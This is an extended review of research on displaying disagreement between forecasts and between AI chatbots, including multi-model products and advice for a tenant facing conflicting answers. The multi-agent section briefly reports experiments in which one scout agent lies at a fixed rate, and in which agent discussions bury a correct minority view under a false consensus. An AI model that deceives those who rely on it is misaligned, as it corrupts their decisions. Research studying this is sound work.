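During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups published forecasts of deaths in the United States. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) tested how many of these forecasts a chart should include. In two experiments in November 2021, 499 Americans each saw 16 charts of current forecasts. One had a 95% interval, one had a single median forecast, and the others had between 2 and 15 separate lines. Participants rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

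In the first experiment, trust rose with the number of lines and levelled off at six to nine. People still trusted the interval and the single forecast more than any set of separate lines. Trust in nine lines was about 20 points lower than trust in the interval.

People were least sure of the trend when they saw two forecast lines. In one group of 99, 49 people answered "unsure" after seeing two lines, compared with 6 after a single forecast and 5 after the interval. The visible conflict between forecasts therefore worked as a warning, at least in that people noticed they did not know the trend.

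The charts that people trusted most also led to some of the worst predictions. Deaths fell by 32% over the two weeks, and people were generally least likely to predict a fall after seeing the interval or the single forecast. This is weak evidence about accuracy because both experiments used the same two weeks, so any chart that made people more optimistic would have led to better predictions. Consistent with this, adding a worst-case forecast made predictions worse.

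*Striking a Balance* (2024) is a better test, because it used forecasts from five different weeks of the pandemic. Participants clicked on a chart to mark how many deaths they expected in four weeks, then marked the range of outcomes they thought possible. One display reduced the 24 to 44 available forecasts to eight representative lines, keeping any outliers. The table gives the study's estimates for a typical participant in the first experiment, which had 695 people. Errors and widths are in pixels on the chart.

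| Display | Error of the prediction | Width of the marked range | Outcome inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts as lines | 93 | 159 | 52% |
| Eight selected lines | 78 | 164 | 60% |
| Interval | 96 | 154 | 37% |
| Average only | 97 | 90 | 16% |

The eight lines significantly reduced the error compared with showing every forecast, and a second experiment with 389 people confirmed this. In the last column, the difference between these two displays could be due to chance. People who saw only the average did not imagine a realistic spread on their own. They marked ranges 43% narrower than people who saw all the lines, and the actual outcome usually fell outside those ranges.

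An interval can also hide the shape of an epidemic. Suppose three model runs each predict a peak of 1,000 cases a day, one in June, one in July and one in August, with hardly any cases in the other months. The average of the runs never rises much above 333. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes this problem in official reports. The Australian team drew several individual runs over the intervals, which helped to stop readers mistaking the edges of a band for predicted case counts, though the team had no capacity to test the effect formally.

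### What a percentage label adds

In a third experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same COVID-19 interval with different labels. People's trust changed with the label but not in proportion to it, averaging 51 when the label was 25%, 53 when it was 50%, 70 when it was 95% and 67 when it was 99%.

An interval labelled 25% can be as well calibrated as one labelled 95%, provided that the outcome falls inside it a quarter of the time. People's high trust in the 25% interval may therefore be less worrying than the researchers thought. Expecting the outcome to fall inside the interval would be a more serious mistake, but the researchers did not ask participants about that.

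### Skin-cancer advice with a frequency

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested whether people use an AI's confidence more sensibly when they see it as a frequency. The confidence scores came from a single neural network rather than an ensemble, and the researchers adjusted them to match the network's accuracy more closely. The study is therefore evidence about how to word uncertainty from any source.

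Fifty people without medical training, mostly young and well educated, judged whether 15 photographs showed a skin cancer or a harmless mole. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Each participant saw one of four formats:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with the network's raw confidence, such as 82
- the verdict with the calibrated confidence, such as 72
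- the verdict with the calibrated confidence as a frequency

People who saw the frequency switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident. In the other three groups, switching was unrelated to the AI's confidence. Seeing the frequency also made people less overconfident. When a participant and the AI had made the same mistake, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points on average if they saw only the verdict, but fell by 2.5 points if they saw the frequency.

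Showing the frequency did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and a participant had started with the right answer, the participant gave it up 44% of the time with the verdict alone, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. Each rate rests on about 20 cases, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Across all four groups, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 53% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Participants' accuracy still rose from 53% to 67%, because the AI was right much more often than they were, but accepting every verdict would have given 80%.

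One reason is that the AI's confidence was not a very good guide to whether it was right. Its raw confidence averaged about 90% on the photographs it got right and 80% on the three it got wrong. It classified one cancer as harmless with 94% confidence, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer. Nobody can avoid that kind of error by reading the confidence figure correctly.

Participants may have responded to confidence in the frequency format partly because its wording exaggerated the differences. For a confidence of 72%, they read that in 100 similar cases the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 really would be. The second number is roughly 72% of 72. By the same rule, a confidence of 90% becomes 81 and 60% becomes 36, so a difference of 30 points grows to 45. A plain statement such as "right in 72 of 100 similar cases" might have had a smaller effect.

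### Earnings ranges for gig drivers

Laboratory participants see a range for a few minutes and rarely find out whether it was accurate. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 51 ride-hailing and delivery drivers in four US cities who did find out. The drivers were given a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn, and they could use it for seven days over a two-week period.

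The tool averaged what other drivers had earned in the same city at the same hour of the week, so again there was no ensemble. Its range ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of those earnings, which shows how much earnings vary rather than how much several models disagree. The researchers randomly varied whether the estimates appeared as a weekly average, daily averages, a range, or a range with more cautious wording. All four versions also included hourly estimates.

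Before using the tool, drivers who saw the range trusted the tool more than those who saw the weekly average (4.2 compared with 3.3 out of 5). The researchers had expected the opposite, because a range makes possible errors visible. The cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn, cancelled this gain in trust. By the end of the trial, trust did not differ significantly between the four versions.

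Reliance followed a different pattern. The table gives the study's estimates of how often drivers used the tool as much or more after a day when they felt they had earned less than both the tool's estimate and their own expectations.

| Display | Kept using the tool |
|---|---|
| Weekly average | 32% |
| Daily averages | 60% |
| Range | 50% |
| Range with cautious wording | 59% |

The daily averages and the cautiously worded range were significantly better than the weekly average, while the plain range was not. Cautious wording may have prepared drivers for bad days. These results are tentative because the groups had only about 13 people each and 18 of the 51 drivers dropped out before the seventh day.

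In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen a range admitted to focusing on the optimistic end. Two found it hard to believe that any driver could earn as little as the pessimistic figure, although a tenth of past earnings were even lower. For one of them, this disbelief was a major reason for losing trust in the tool.

### Ensemble or single model

There is some evidence that people rely less on an ensemble than on a single forecast, as we would expect if seeing the spread makes them cautious. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment by Leffrang and Müller in which people estimated COVID-19 hospital admissions before and after seeing a forecast. Those who saw an ensemble of lines moved their estimates towards the forecast less than those who saw a single line or a 95% interval.

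Showing forecasts separately can nevertheless be persuasive. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* tested eight ways of presenting forecasts on about 1,200 Californians. One chart showed 35 forecasts by different research groups. Padilla and colleagues reported that this chart and one with six forecasts chosen by an expert were the most likely to change people's beliefs. Both made people think that they and others were at greater risk, even though the forecasts disagreed.

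These comparisons do not show whether people relied on the ensemble less in the right cases. The used-car study by Mishra and colleagues came closer to testing this, although its two assessments came from one model, not an ensemble. Participants tended to reject wrong advice more often when the assessments disagreed, even if they could not see the disagreement, perhaps because the cars themselves looked suspicious. Mishra and colleagues suggest that seeing the disagreement may have made no difference because the interface did not explain what it meant.

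### When the models share data or assumptions

The spread of an ensemble includes only the errors on which its members differ. Each forecast can be written as:

forecast = truth + shared error + own error

The shared error moves every forecast by the same amount, so it has no effect on the distance between them. If the shared error has a standard deviation of S, each model's own error has one of D, and there are N models, then:

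typical error of the average forecast = √(S² + D²/N)

The spread measures D but not S. Suppose the ten river models all use the same rainfall forecast, which typically throws them off by 0.6 metres, while their own errors are typically 0.2 metres. Their average is 3.5 metres, and a range of two standard deviations either side runs from 3.1 to 3.9 metres. The average is typically off by 0.6 metres, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the river will peak inside that range only about half the time. It will reach the flood level of 4 metres about 20% of the time, although the range makes a flood look almost impossible. Using a hundred models instead of ten would leave the typical error at 0.6 metres.

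Shared assumptions also distort frequencies, because near-copies of one model are counted separately. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, examined how people react when forecasts bunch together. Participants managed a budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from frost. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so sending them paid off if the chance of frost was at least 20%. Participants gave extra weight to the worst forecast when the forecasts were evenly spread, but tended to discount the outlier when most of the forecasts were close together.

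Discounting an outlying forecast is reasonable if the other models reached their forecasts independently. Suppose five models put the chance of frost at 5% and a sixth puts it at 60%. The average is 14%, which is low enough to leave the frost blankets in the warehouse. If the five are versions of a single model, a chart of the six forecasts looks the same, but there are effectively only two independent forecasts. Their average is 33%, which is high enough to put the blankets out.

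A narrow range can therefore do more harm than no range. A resident who sees only "3.5 metres" may remember that river forecasts are often half a metre out, and move her car. If she sees "3.1 to 3.9 metres", she may assume the water won't reach the car and leave it there. This mainly endangers people who would otherwise have allowed for a larger error. *Striking a Balance* suggests that many would not, since participants who saw only an average were far too sure of the outcome.

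Forecasters can avoid the problem by basing the range on how far past forecasts missed, because those misses include the shared errors. Although the hurricane cone causes confusion, its size is based on the errors in five years of past forecasts.

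## Tools that compare several chatbots

Chatbots answer in paragraphs, so someone has to read the answers to find out whether they conflict, whereas ten river forecasts can be compared on one chart. The tenant can do this by opening several chatbots in separate tabs. Some products send her question to several models, then show the answers side by side, flag the differences, or combine them into a single reply. The tool's design determines whether she still sees any disagreement.

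### Five design choices

Designers first choose which models to ask. Copies of one model are poorly suited to comparison because they tend to make the same choices. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that picks from four chatbots based on how often 19 earlier users had liked their answers to similar requests. Likes are a doubtful guide to accuracy because people rate wrong answers almost as highly as right ones.

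If the models answer separately, any conflict between their answers reaches the next stage. If they discuss the question first, or one model corrects another's draft, they may settle the conflict before the user sees any answer.

Next, the tool has to align the answers by matching passages that deal with the same point. One chatbot may give the notice period in its first line and another in its fourth paragraph. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), which tests a way of combining three models' answers, warns that claims can look compatible but refer to different periods, populations or definitions. Claims can also appear to conflict when both are correct, such as "two months" for a rent increase and "four months" for a sale.

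When the tool finds conflicting answers, it can show both, flag the conflict, or combine them into one answer that hides it. The designers also choose how to produce any summary, usually with another model, which can favor the wrong answer.

### One question in three displays

Suppose the tenant asks three chatbots how much notice her landlord must give before selling. Two answer two months, and the third correctly answers four. The table shows what she might see with each kind of display, including three ways a model could combine the answers into one.

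| Display | What the tenant sees | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Three full answers, each with a notice period somewhere in the text | That they conflict, if she finds the three sentences, and what reasons and sources each answer gives |
| Conflict flag | "Models disagree on the notice period: two months (2), four months (1)" | Which point to check, and how the vote split |
| Fused, majority wins | "Your landlord must give you two months' notice" | A wrong answer, with no warning |
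| Fused, compromise | "Notice is two to four months, depending on your situation" | That the period varies, but not which figure applies to her |
| Fused, conflict resolved | "Four months for a sale. Two months is the notice you give if you leave" | The right answer, and where the other figure comes from |

The last of the five versions is the most useful, and it gives her more than a flag alone could. But she cannot tell which of the three kinds of fused answer she has received, because they all read like finished advice.

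If two chatbots had been right and one wrong, the flag would have looked the same with the figures swapped. Fusing the answers would then have given her the correct one without a false alarm. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often each case occurs. Debating AI agents split 2 to 1 on 686 of 1,754 questions (39%), and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits.

A tool that always followed the majority would therefore have dropped a correct answer on 10% of the questions. A tool that flagged every split would have interrupted the user on 39% of them, and up to 511 of the 686 flags would have been false alarms, because the majority's answer was correct. The extra interruptions seem justified for a question about a notice period or a drug dose, but probably not for a pub quiz.

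### Can a model recognise a correct minority?

Fusing the answers would be better than flagging disagreement if the model that writes the summary could identify when the minority is right. Some models can sometimes do this. In *PoTRE* (2026), four agents answered each question and a further step combined their answers. When wrong answers outvoted the right one, this step recovered the right answer in 22% to 41% of cases, depending on the model.

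*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found even larger differences between two sets of mathematics problems. When only a minority was right, an AI judge picked the correct answer in 7% of cases on GSM8K but 73% on AMC, a set of competition problems. The judge also rejected correct majorities in 10% of cases on GSM8K and 17% on AMC. Counting votes would therefore have worked better on GSM8K unless correct minorities were much more common than correct majorities, while the judge would have worked better on AMC if there was at least about one correct minority for every four correct majorities.

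The paper's method looks for the point where the competing lines of reasoning diverge and checks the evidence there. It recovered 65% of the correct minority answers on GSM8K and 82% on AMC. A summariser that follows this approach might do better than one that reads three complete answers and chooses one.

The choice of summariser matters too. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might be unreliable, so it could catch the liar only by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of route decisions stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the weaker Sonnet models. The agents had several rounds to find the liar, whereas a model summarising three answers to the tenant's question sees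 only one answer from each chatbot.

Fused answers also lose correct details that only one model supplied. In *An Inspectable LLM Council*, a model that fused three answers directly kept 44% of the good points that only one of them had made. Adding a separate analysis stage before the writing raised this to 51%. In their own trial, described in *Why one AI is better than four*, Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren (2026) found that only about one in four such points survived. When two models agree on a wrong answer and the third is right, the correct answer is one of these points.

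### When the models confer first

A correct minority view can also disappear earlier, while the models are talking to each other. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists have long used to study groups of people. Four agents discuss two options, such as two properties, and then vote. The facts they all hold favour the wrong option, but individual agents hold other facts that should decide the choice. For example, all four might know that a house is cheap and central, while only one knows that its foundations are failing.

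Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each of its models. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most of the groups therefore did worse than a coin toss, although tied votes also counted as failures. *HiddenBench* (2025), a benchmark built on the same kind of task, cites 1985 research on this problem in human groups, which found that discussion favours the facts everyone already has.

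These rates don't show how often a commercial product would fail, since Anthropic arranged the facts so that the ones the models shared were misleading. But something similar could happen when chatbots search the web. Suppose one finds the government's current guidance for the tenant and the other two find pages from before the law changed. If they answer separately, she sees a 2 to 1 split. If they discuss the question first and the one with the current guidance adopts the others' answer, she sees all three agree on two months. The discussion has hidden their disagreement, and the unanimous answer will probably make her more confident in the error.

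Anthropic counted final votes, so its results do not show how many groups included an agent that initially favoured the right option. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined systems whose agents discuss medical questions, and found that a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view in 728 of 15,601 checks (4.7%). The rate ranged from 2.6% to 6.4% across six sets of questions. These are shares of all checks, and the rate would be higher among discussions that had a correct minority to suppress.

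### How LLMartini merges answers

Shi and colleagues' prototype sorts each request into a category, then sends it to some or all of DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Doubao and Gemini. By default, a request for new writing goes to all four, while a factual question goes to the two with the best ratings in its category. The tenant would therefore get no majority unless she added a third model.

When the user asks for a fused answer, the prototype works through these steps:

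1. A language model judges how much the answers differ. If they differ too much, it recommends showing them side by side.
2. Otherwise, it divides each answer into blocks, such as the main information and the summary, and then into units of about a sentence or a paragraph.
3. It decides which units from different chatbots match.
4. A second pass smooths the wording and checks the divisions.

Text that only one chatbot produced has that chatbot's colour. When several chatbots produced similar text, the program merges it and leaves it uncoloured, which the designers intend as a sign of "high consensus and reliability". When chatbots cover the same point differently, the program keeps both versions, and the user can switch between them with arrows that appear when she hovers over the text.

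Someone who wants a warning needs the opposite arrangement. In the tenant's 2 to 1 split, the program would show one notice period, and she would see the other only if she moved her cursor over the first. A shared error would appear as plain text, the style reserved for the most dependable material. The prototype could also miss the conflict if the language model merged "two months' notice" and "four months' notice" as similar. Shi and colleagues do not report how often it makes such mistakes.

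Eighteen people with an average age of 25 tested the LLMartini prototype. Each completed 12 tasks with it and 12 by switching between ordinary chatbot tabs and combining the answers by hand.

| Measure | LLMartini | Separate tabs |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 2.59 minutes | 3.40 minutes |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 75.6 | 49.7 |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 40.6 | 59.7 |
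| Willingness to use it (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 4.1 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The time saved was about 49 seconds a task, not counting the wait for the models to respond.

The study did not test accuracy or reliance on wrong answers. Participants made up their own questions within set topics, so there was no answer key, and a task ended when they accepted a combined answer. Someone who quickly accepted a wrong notice period would have counted as a fast success. The paper lists "error rate" among the improvements but gives no figures for errors.

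Some participants in the study used the merged passages as a "quality filter" and judged information reliable because several chatbots had produced it. Similarly, in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), five people used interfaces including one that showed ten answers from a single model to the same factual question, and some of them took consistency as a sign of accuracy. Relying on agreement in this way misses errors that the answers share. Other participants in the LLMartini study noticed that the tool sometimes dropped details when it fused long answers, and they checked the originals.

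### Products on the market

Microsoft's Researcher tool, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, its Model Council mode gives the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. In Critique mode, by contrast, GPT writes a draft and Claude reviews and improves it before the user sees it. Critique is the default once an organisation's administrator has allowed Anthropic's models.

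| Product or mode | Models | Do they see each other's answers? | What happens to a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Model Council | One from OpenAI, one from Anthropic | No | A judge model describes it, and both reports stay available |
| Microsoft Critique | GPT drafts, Claude reviews | Yes, the reviewer reads the draft | The reviewer settles it before the user sees the report |
| Perplexity Model Council | Three, from different companies | No | A separate model resolves it if possible and marks what remains |
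| OneAnswerAI, fusion mode | One each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | No | The app flags it and accepts only what has consensus behind it |

If GPT's draft gave the tenant two months and Claude corrected it to four, Critique would give her the right answer without showing that the models had disagreed, which would be better for her than a warning. But if Claude missed the mistake, or introduced one, she would have no sign of that either. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), reports that Critique scored 2.6 points higher than the single-model version on factual accuracy and 3.0 points higher on presentation, based on 100 research tasks graded by GPT-5.2. The announcement includes no such results for Model Council, and no test of what users do with either mode.

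Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its own Model Council with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, all of which now have successors. According to CIOL, a technology news site, a synthesiser model reviews the three answers, resolves conflicts where it can and marks where the answers still differ. By that description, the tenant might get no flag if the synthesiser wrongly treated the conflict as resolved. The newsletter lucijatomsic reports that subscribers can see all three answers, so she could still find the conflict by reading them.

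The phone app OneAnswerAI is a consensus filter. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* is largely promotional, so it is useful for understanding the app's design but is not evidence that the app works. The answer the tenant would get from such a filter depends on how many models must agree. If two out of three are enough, the filter removes the only correct answer. If all three must agree, it leaves out the notice period, which is less helpful but also less dangerous. Under either rule, it would let through any error that all three models shared.

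### Cost, delay and reading

Few people seem to compare chatbots by hand. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, comparing chatbots and asking a chatbot how confident it was were the two least common of seven ways to check an answer. Almost all of the 1,000 respondents checked some answers, but only 14 always did.

Shi and colleagues' survey of 383 people, with an average age of 24, seems to contradict this, because 93% reported using two or more models. The paper's introduction describes them as actively comparing outputs, but the reported result covers only how many models people use, not whether they ask those models the same question.

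A tool that compares answers automatically could therefore reach people who would never compare them themselves. It also costs more to run. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent needs for the same task. Some of those tokens go to messages between agents, so three separate answers and a summary would probably fall near the bottom of the range.

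*Perplexity Launches "Model Council" to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* reports that Perplexity's Model Council was available at launch only to Max subscribers, and lucijatomsic gives the subscription price as $200 a month. OneAnswerAI charges about $18 a month for up to 40 questions a day. Its free plan offers no comparison, because only Gemini answers. Microsoft's Model Council requires a Copilot licence and membership of an early-access programme. The tenant, who has only one question, can compare answers without paying by pasting it into two free chatbots.

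Models that answer separately can work at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one and any summary. Discussion takes longer because each round can't start until the previous one ends. Neither delay matters much to someone who has weeks to respond to her landlord.

Reading is the heavier burden. Three 400-word answers take about five minutes to read at an ordinary speed, while one takes under two, and people in the Nobel experiment generally understood less with three passages than with two. Warren and colleagues' respondents were neutral on average about whether checking takes too much time (2.9 out of 5), but they could still include a large group who find it tedious. A conflict flag adds only a line or two. A good compromise would show one answer with the conflicts flagged in place and let the user open the competing passages. The flag should also give the split, since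 a 3 to 2 vote deserves much less weight than a 4 to 1 vote.

### Evidence for non-experts

Neither the LLMartini study nor Microsoft's announcement reports a test of whether these tools help people without subject knowledge reach more correct answers. A proper test would give such people questions with known answers, including some that most of the models get wrong, and record their final answers. It would also have to compare the tool with a single chatbot. Shi and colleagues compared LLMartini only with a slower way of consulting the same models.

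Ratings of trust or satisfaction cannot replace such a test. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in a chatbot's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. In a study, 26 people used both this interface and an ordinary one. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but how much they relied on it did not differ significantly. One explanation the researchers suggest is that several participants were short of time and did little editing of the model's text. A conflict flag could likewise make users more suspicious of an answer without stopping them from using it.

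The most relevant evidence still comes from the experiments with panels and second opinions, where seeing disagreement mainly made people more cautious. Those participants saw little more than votes or short explanations. A tool that also links to the sentence and source behind each answer might do better, and this feature is the most worth testing on people like the tenant.

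## What a non-expert can do when the answers conflict

When one chatbot answers two months and another four, the tenant knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. She can choose between them, look for better evidence or put off the decision.

### Choosing between the answers

Asking more chatbots and following the majority is sound when they are fairly accurate on the subject and make different mistakes. The tenant can check part of this by looking at the sources the chatbots link to. Two chatbots that rely on the same outdated web page should count as one vote.

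Trusting the stronger model can work better, since a model that is 95% accurate is right in about 93% of its disagreements with one that is 60% accurate. But she needs to know which model is stronger on housing law, and she can't learn much about that from a model's general reputation. It is a better sign if one chatbot links to the current guidance and the other links to nothing.

Choosing the answer that feels familiar or sounds pleasant is a poor method. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants whose chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with it. This effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, which the paper emphasises, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large. Friendliness therefore seems to make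 people more likely to agree without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The tenant could also try to judge the arguments herself. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* calls this the least palatable response to conflicting experts, partly because people tend to think they understand complex processes better than they do. The debate experiments were more encouraging, but people did best when the debaters could quote evidence. The arguments may be most useful for helping her find a source.

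### Opening a source

The tenant's best option is the government's guidance, as long as she finds the line about a sale and not one of the lines giving a two-month period for other kinds of notice.

An ordinary web search is less dependable. Yazan and colleagues found that visiting more non-AI websites did not predict higher accuracy, but they had chosen questions on which online sources were confusing or contradictory. For example, they counted Colombia as the South American country with the most plant diversity after Brazil, while a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher. Unlike the notice period, that question has no official page that settles it.

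Searching can even strengthen a mistaken belief. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who searched for information about false or misleading news articles became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. The tenant should therefore search for the notice period for a sale without including either chatbot's figure, because a search for "two months' notice" is likely to find pages that mention two months even if they aren't about sales.

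### Calling in a second person

Asking a person is sound if that person knows the subject and has not simply asked the same chatbot. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule for when to do this, called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge a case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI help and breaks the tie.

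The researchers compared this rule with ordinary AI advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. They used ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Every case had two possible answers.

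The rule was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. It required a second human judgment in 20% to 49% of cases, so 100 cases would need 120 to 149 human judgments.

The researchers calculated these results instead of running a live trial. They took judgments that people had made without AI and worked out what each possible pair would have decided under the rule. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and might take more care over it or try to guess which side was the AI.

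The rule also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task about fake hotel reviews. People without AI were right only 51% of the time on that task, which is close to guessing, so they could not help much as tie-breakers.

The choice of tie-breaker mattered in other tasks too. In five data sets, the researchers sorted people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. When the tie-breaker came from the top group, the rule beat ordinary advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and by 5.6 points for the strongest. The rule did slightly worse than ordinary advice for first judges in all three groups when the tie-breaker came from the bottom group.

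*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the same rule with a majority vote of three people. In six data sets, the rule was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The paper's calculations show that the rule can beat both the human vote and the AI alone when people and the AI are about equally accurate and their errors are not strongly correlated, but not when they make nearly the same decisions.

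The tenant can adapt the rule by using her two chatbots' answers as the first two judgments and asking an adviser at Shelter or Citizens Advice to break the tie. Before mentioning either chatbot's answer, she should ask how much notice a landlord must give for a sale, so that the adviser judges independently. The adviser could also give an answer that differs from both chatbots', which the two-answer experiments did not allow.

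### Why a fixed rule can beat discretion

The rule's advantage came from how it settled disagreements. On average, the AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. The table applies the study's average rates to 1,000 cases.

| Disagreement | Cases | Right final answers with AI advice | Right final answers with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
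| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| All disagreements | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers. They switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 18 points. The tie-breakers were only slightly better at telling when the AI was right. They did better mainly because they sided with it more often, and it was right in most of the disagreements.

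Someone who has already answered a question tends to favour her own answer, as in Elga's example of the two friends judging horse races. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend, and a fixed rule settles the disagreement without relying on her judgment when she is least impartial.

The same rule could do harm with a less accurate AI. At these rates, it works better than letting people decide for themselves only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. The rule also lowered people's accuracy more when the AI was wrong, because it made them discard many correct first answers.

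The averages also imply that accepting the AI's answer every time would have been about as accurate as using the rule. The AI was right in 77% of cases and in 210 of the 340 disagreements in the table, the same number that the tie-breakers got right. The case for the rule therefore depends partly on wanting a person to approve each decision, which may matter more for a cancer diagnosis than for a book review.

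### Who checks an answer

A rule like this doesn't depend on a user noticing that she should check. Without one, whether she checks depends a lot on her habits. Of the 199 people in the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 opened a non-AI website for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no significant effect on whether they looked elsewhere.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult an outside source and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to check an answer, since it may repeat its error. Trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the chatbot's performance may have affected people's ratings.

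The researchers measured chatbot literacy by asking people how well they understood seven AI-related terms and topics. Literacy did not predict whether people checked the chatbot's answers, but people with higher literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have been better at judging what they found.

The link between consulting other AI systems and accuracy also seems to reflect the kind of person who consults them, since participants were no more accurate on questions where they used more AI sources than usual.

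Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no link between trust and checking. About two-thirds agreed that they double-checked chatbot information before acting on it. Most respondents were students, many of them in computing or engineering, and they reported their own habits. Yazan and colleagues recorded which websites people opened, so their result is better evidence of what people do, although checking was only a click away in their experiment.

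### Checking, distrust or retreat

Someone who sees conflicting answers might check them, distrust every source, or fall back on what she already believed. Older research on human experts gives some idea of which reaction is likely.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared conflicting sources with sources that were vague but agreed. In the tenant's case, two chatbots would conflict if one answered "two months" and the other "four", and would agree vaguely if both answered "two to four months". People generally preferred the vague agreement and found the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspicious of the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one.

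The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people were almost evenly divided when it was bad. They even preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely, perhaps because one of the sources then offered some hope. Either way, they found the sources less credible.

*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people strongly preferred a vague range to conflicting information when they had to choose between the two, but treated them alike when they compared each with a smaller, certain reward. A chatbot user usually sees only the conflicting information, so she may dislike it less than Smithson's results suggest.

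Conflict aversion could still mislead the designers of comparison tools. If designers ask users which display they prefer, users might choose "two to four months" over a plain statement that the models disagree, even though the range is less useful to the tenant.

People also differ in how they explain a disagreement. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 Americans to each rate seven of 56 forecasts on subjects such as health, crime and the economy. They rated how often experts disagreed, how competent and biased the experts were, and how complex and random the subject was. The researchers then checked which of the other ratings went with greater perceived disagreement.

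| Group | What went with more perceived disagreement |
|---|---|
| Lower scores on reasoning and number tests | Less competent experts |
| Little knowledge of the subject, by their own account | Less competent experts |
| More knowledge of the subject, by their own account | More biased experts |
| Higher scores on reasoning and number tests | More complexity, randomness and bias |

These are correlations, so they do not show that disagreement made people think less of the experts. In two of the groups, the ratings explained only 11% and 20% of the differences in perceived disagreement. Also, the study was about forecasts, on which competent experts can reasonably differ.

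If the pattern carries over to chatbots, the tenant would tend to conclude that both are incompetent and ignore the one that is right. A landlord who knows the subject might suspect bias instead. *Why do scientists disagree* separates causes that lie with the experts from uncertainty in the world, and notes that a dispute can involve both. Uncertainty in the world may explain conflicting answers about the tenant's chances in court, but not two different notice periods for the same sale, which more likely come from an outdated page or a misread question.

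Distrust can also affect what people do. *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty* lists frustration, suspicion and reluctance to follow health advice among the possible effects of conflicting information. There is stronger evidence that people who already have an answer stick with it. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, people kept their own wrong answer in two-thirds of the cases where the AI correctly contradicted it.

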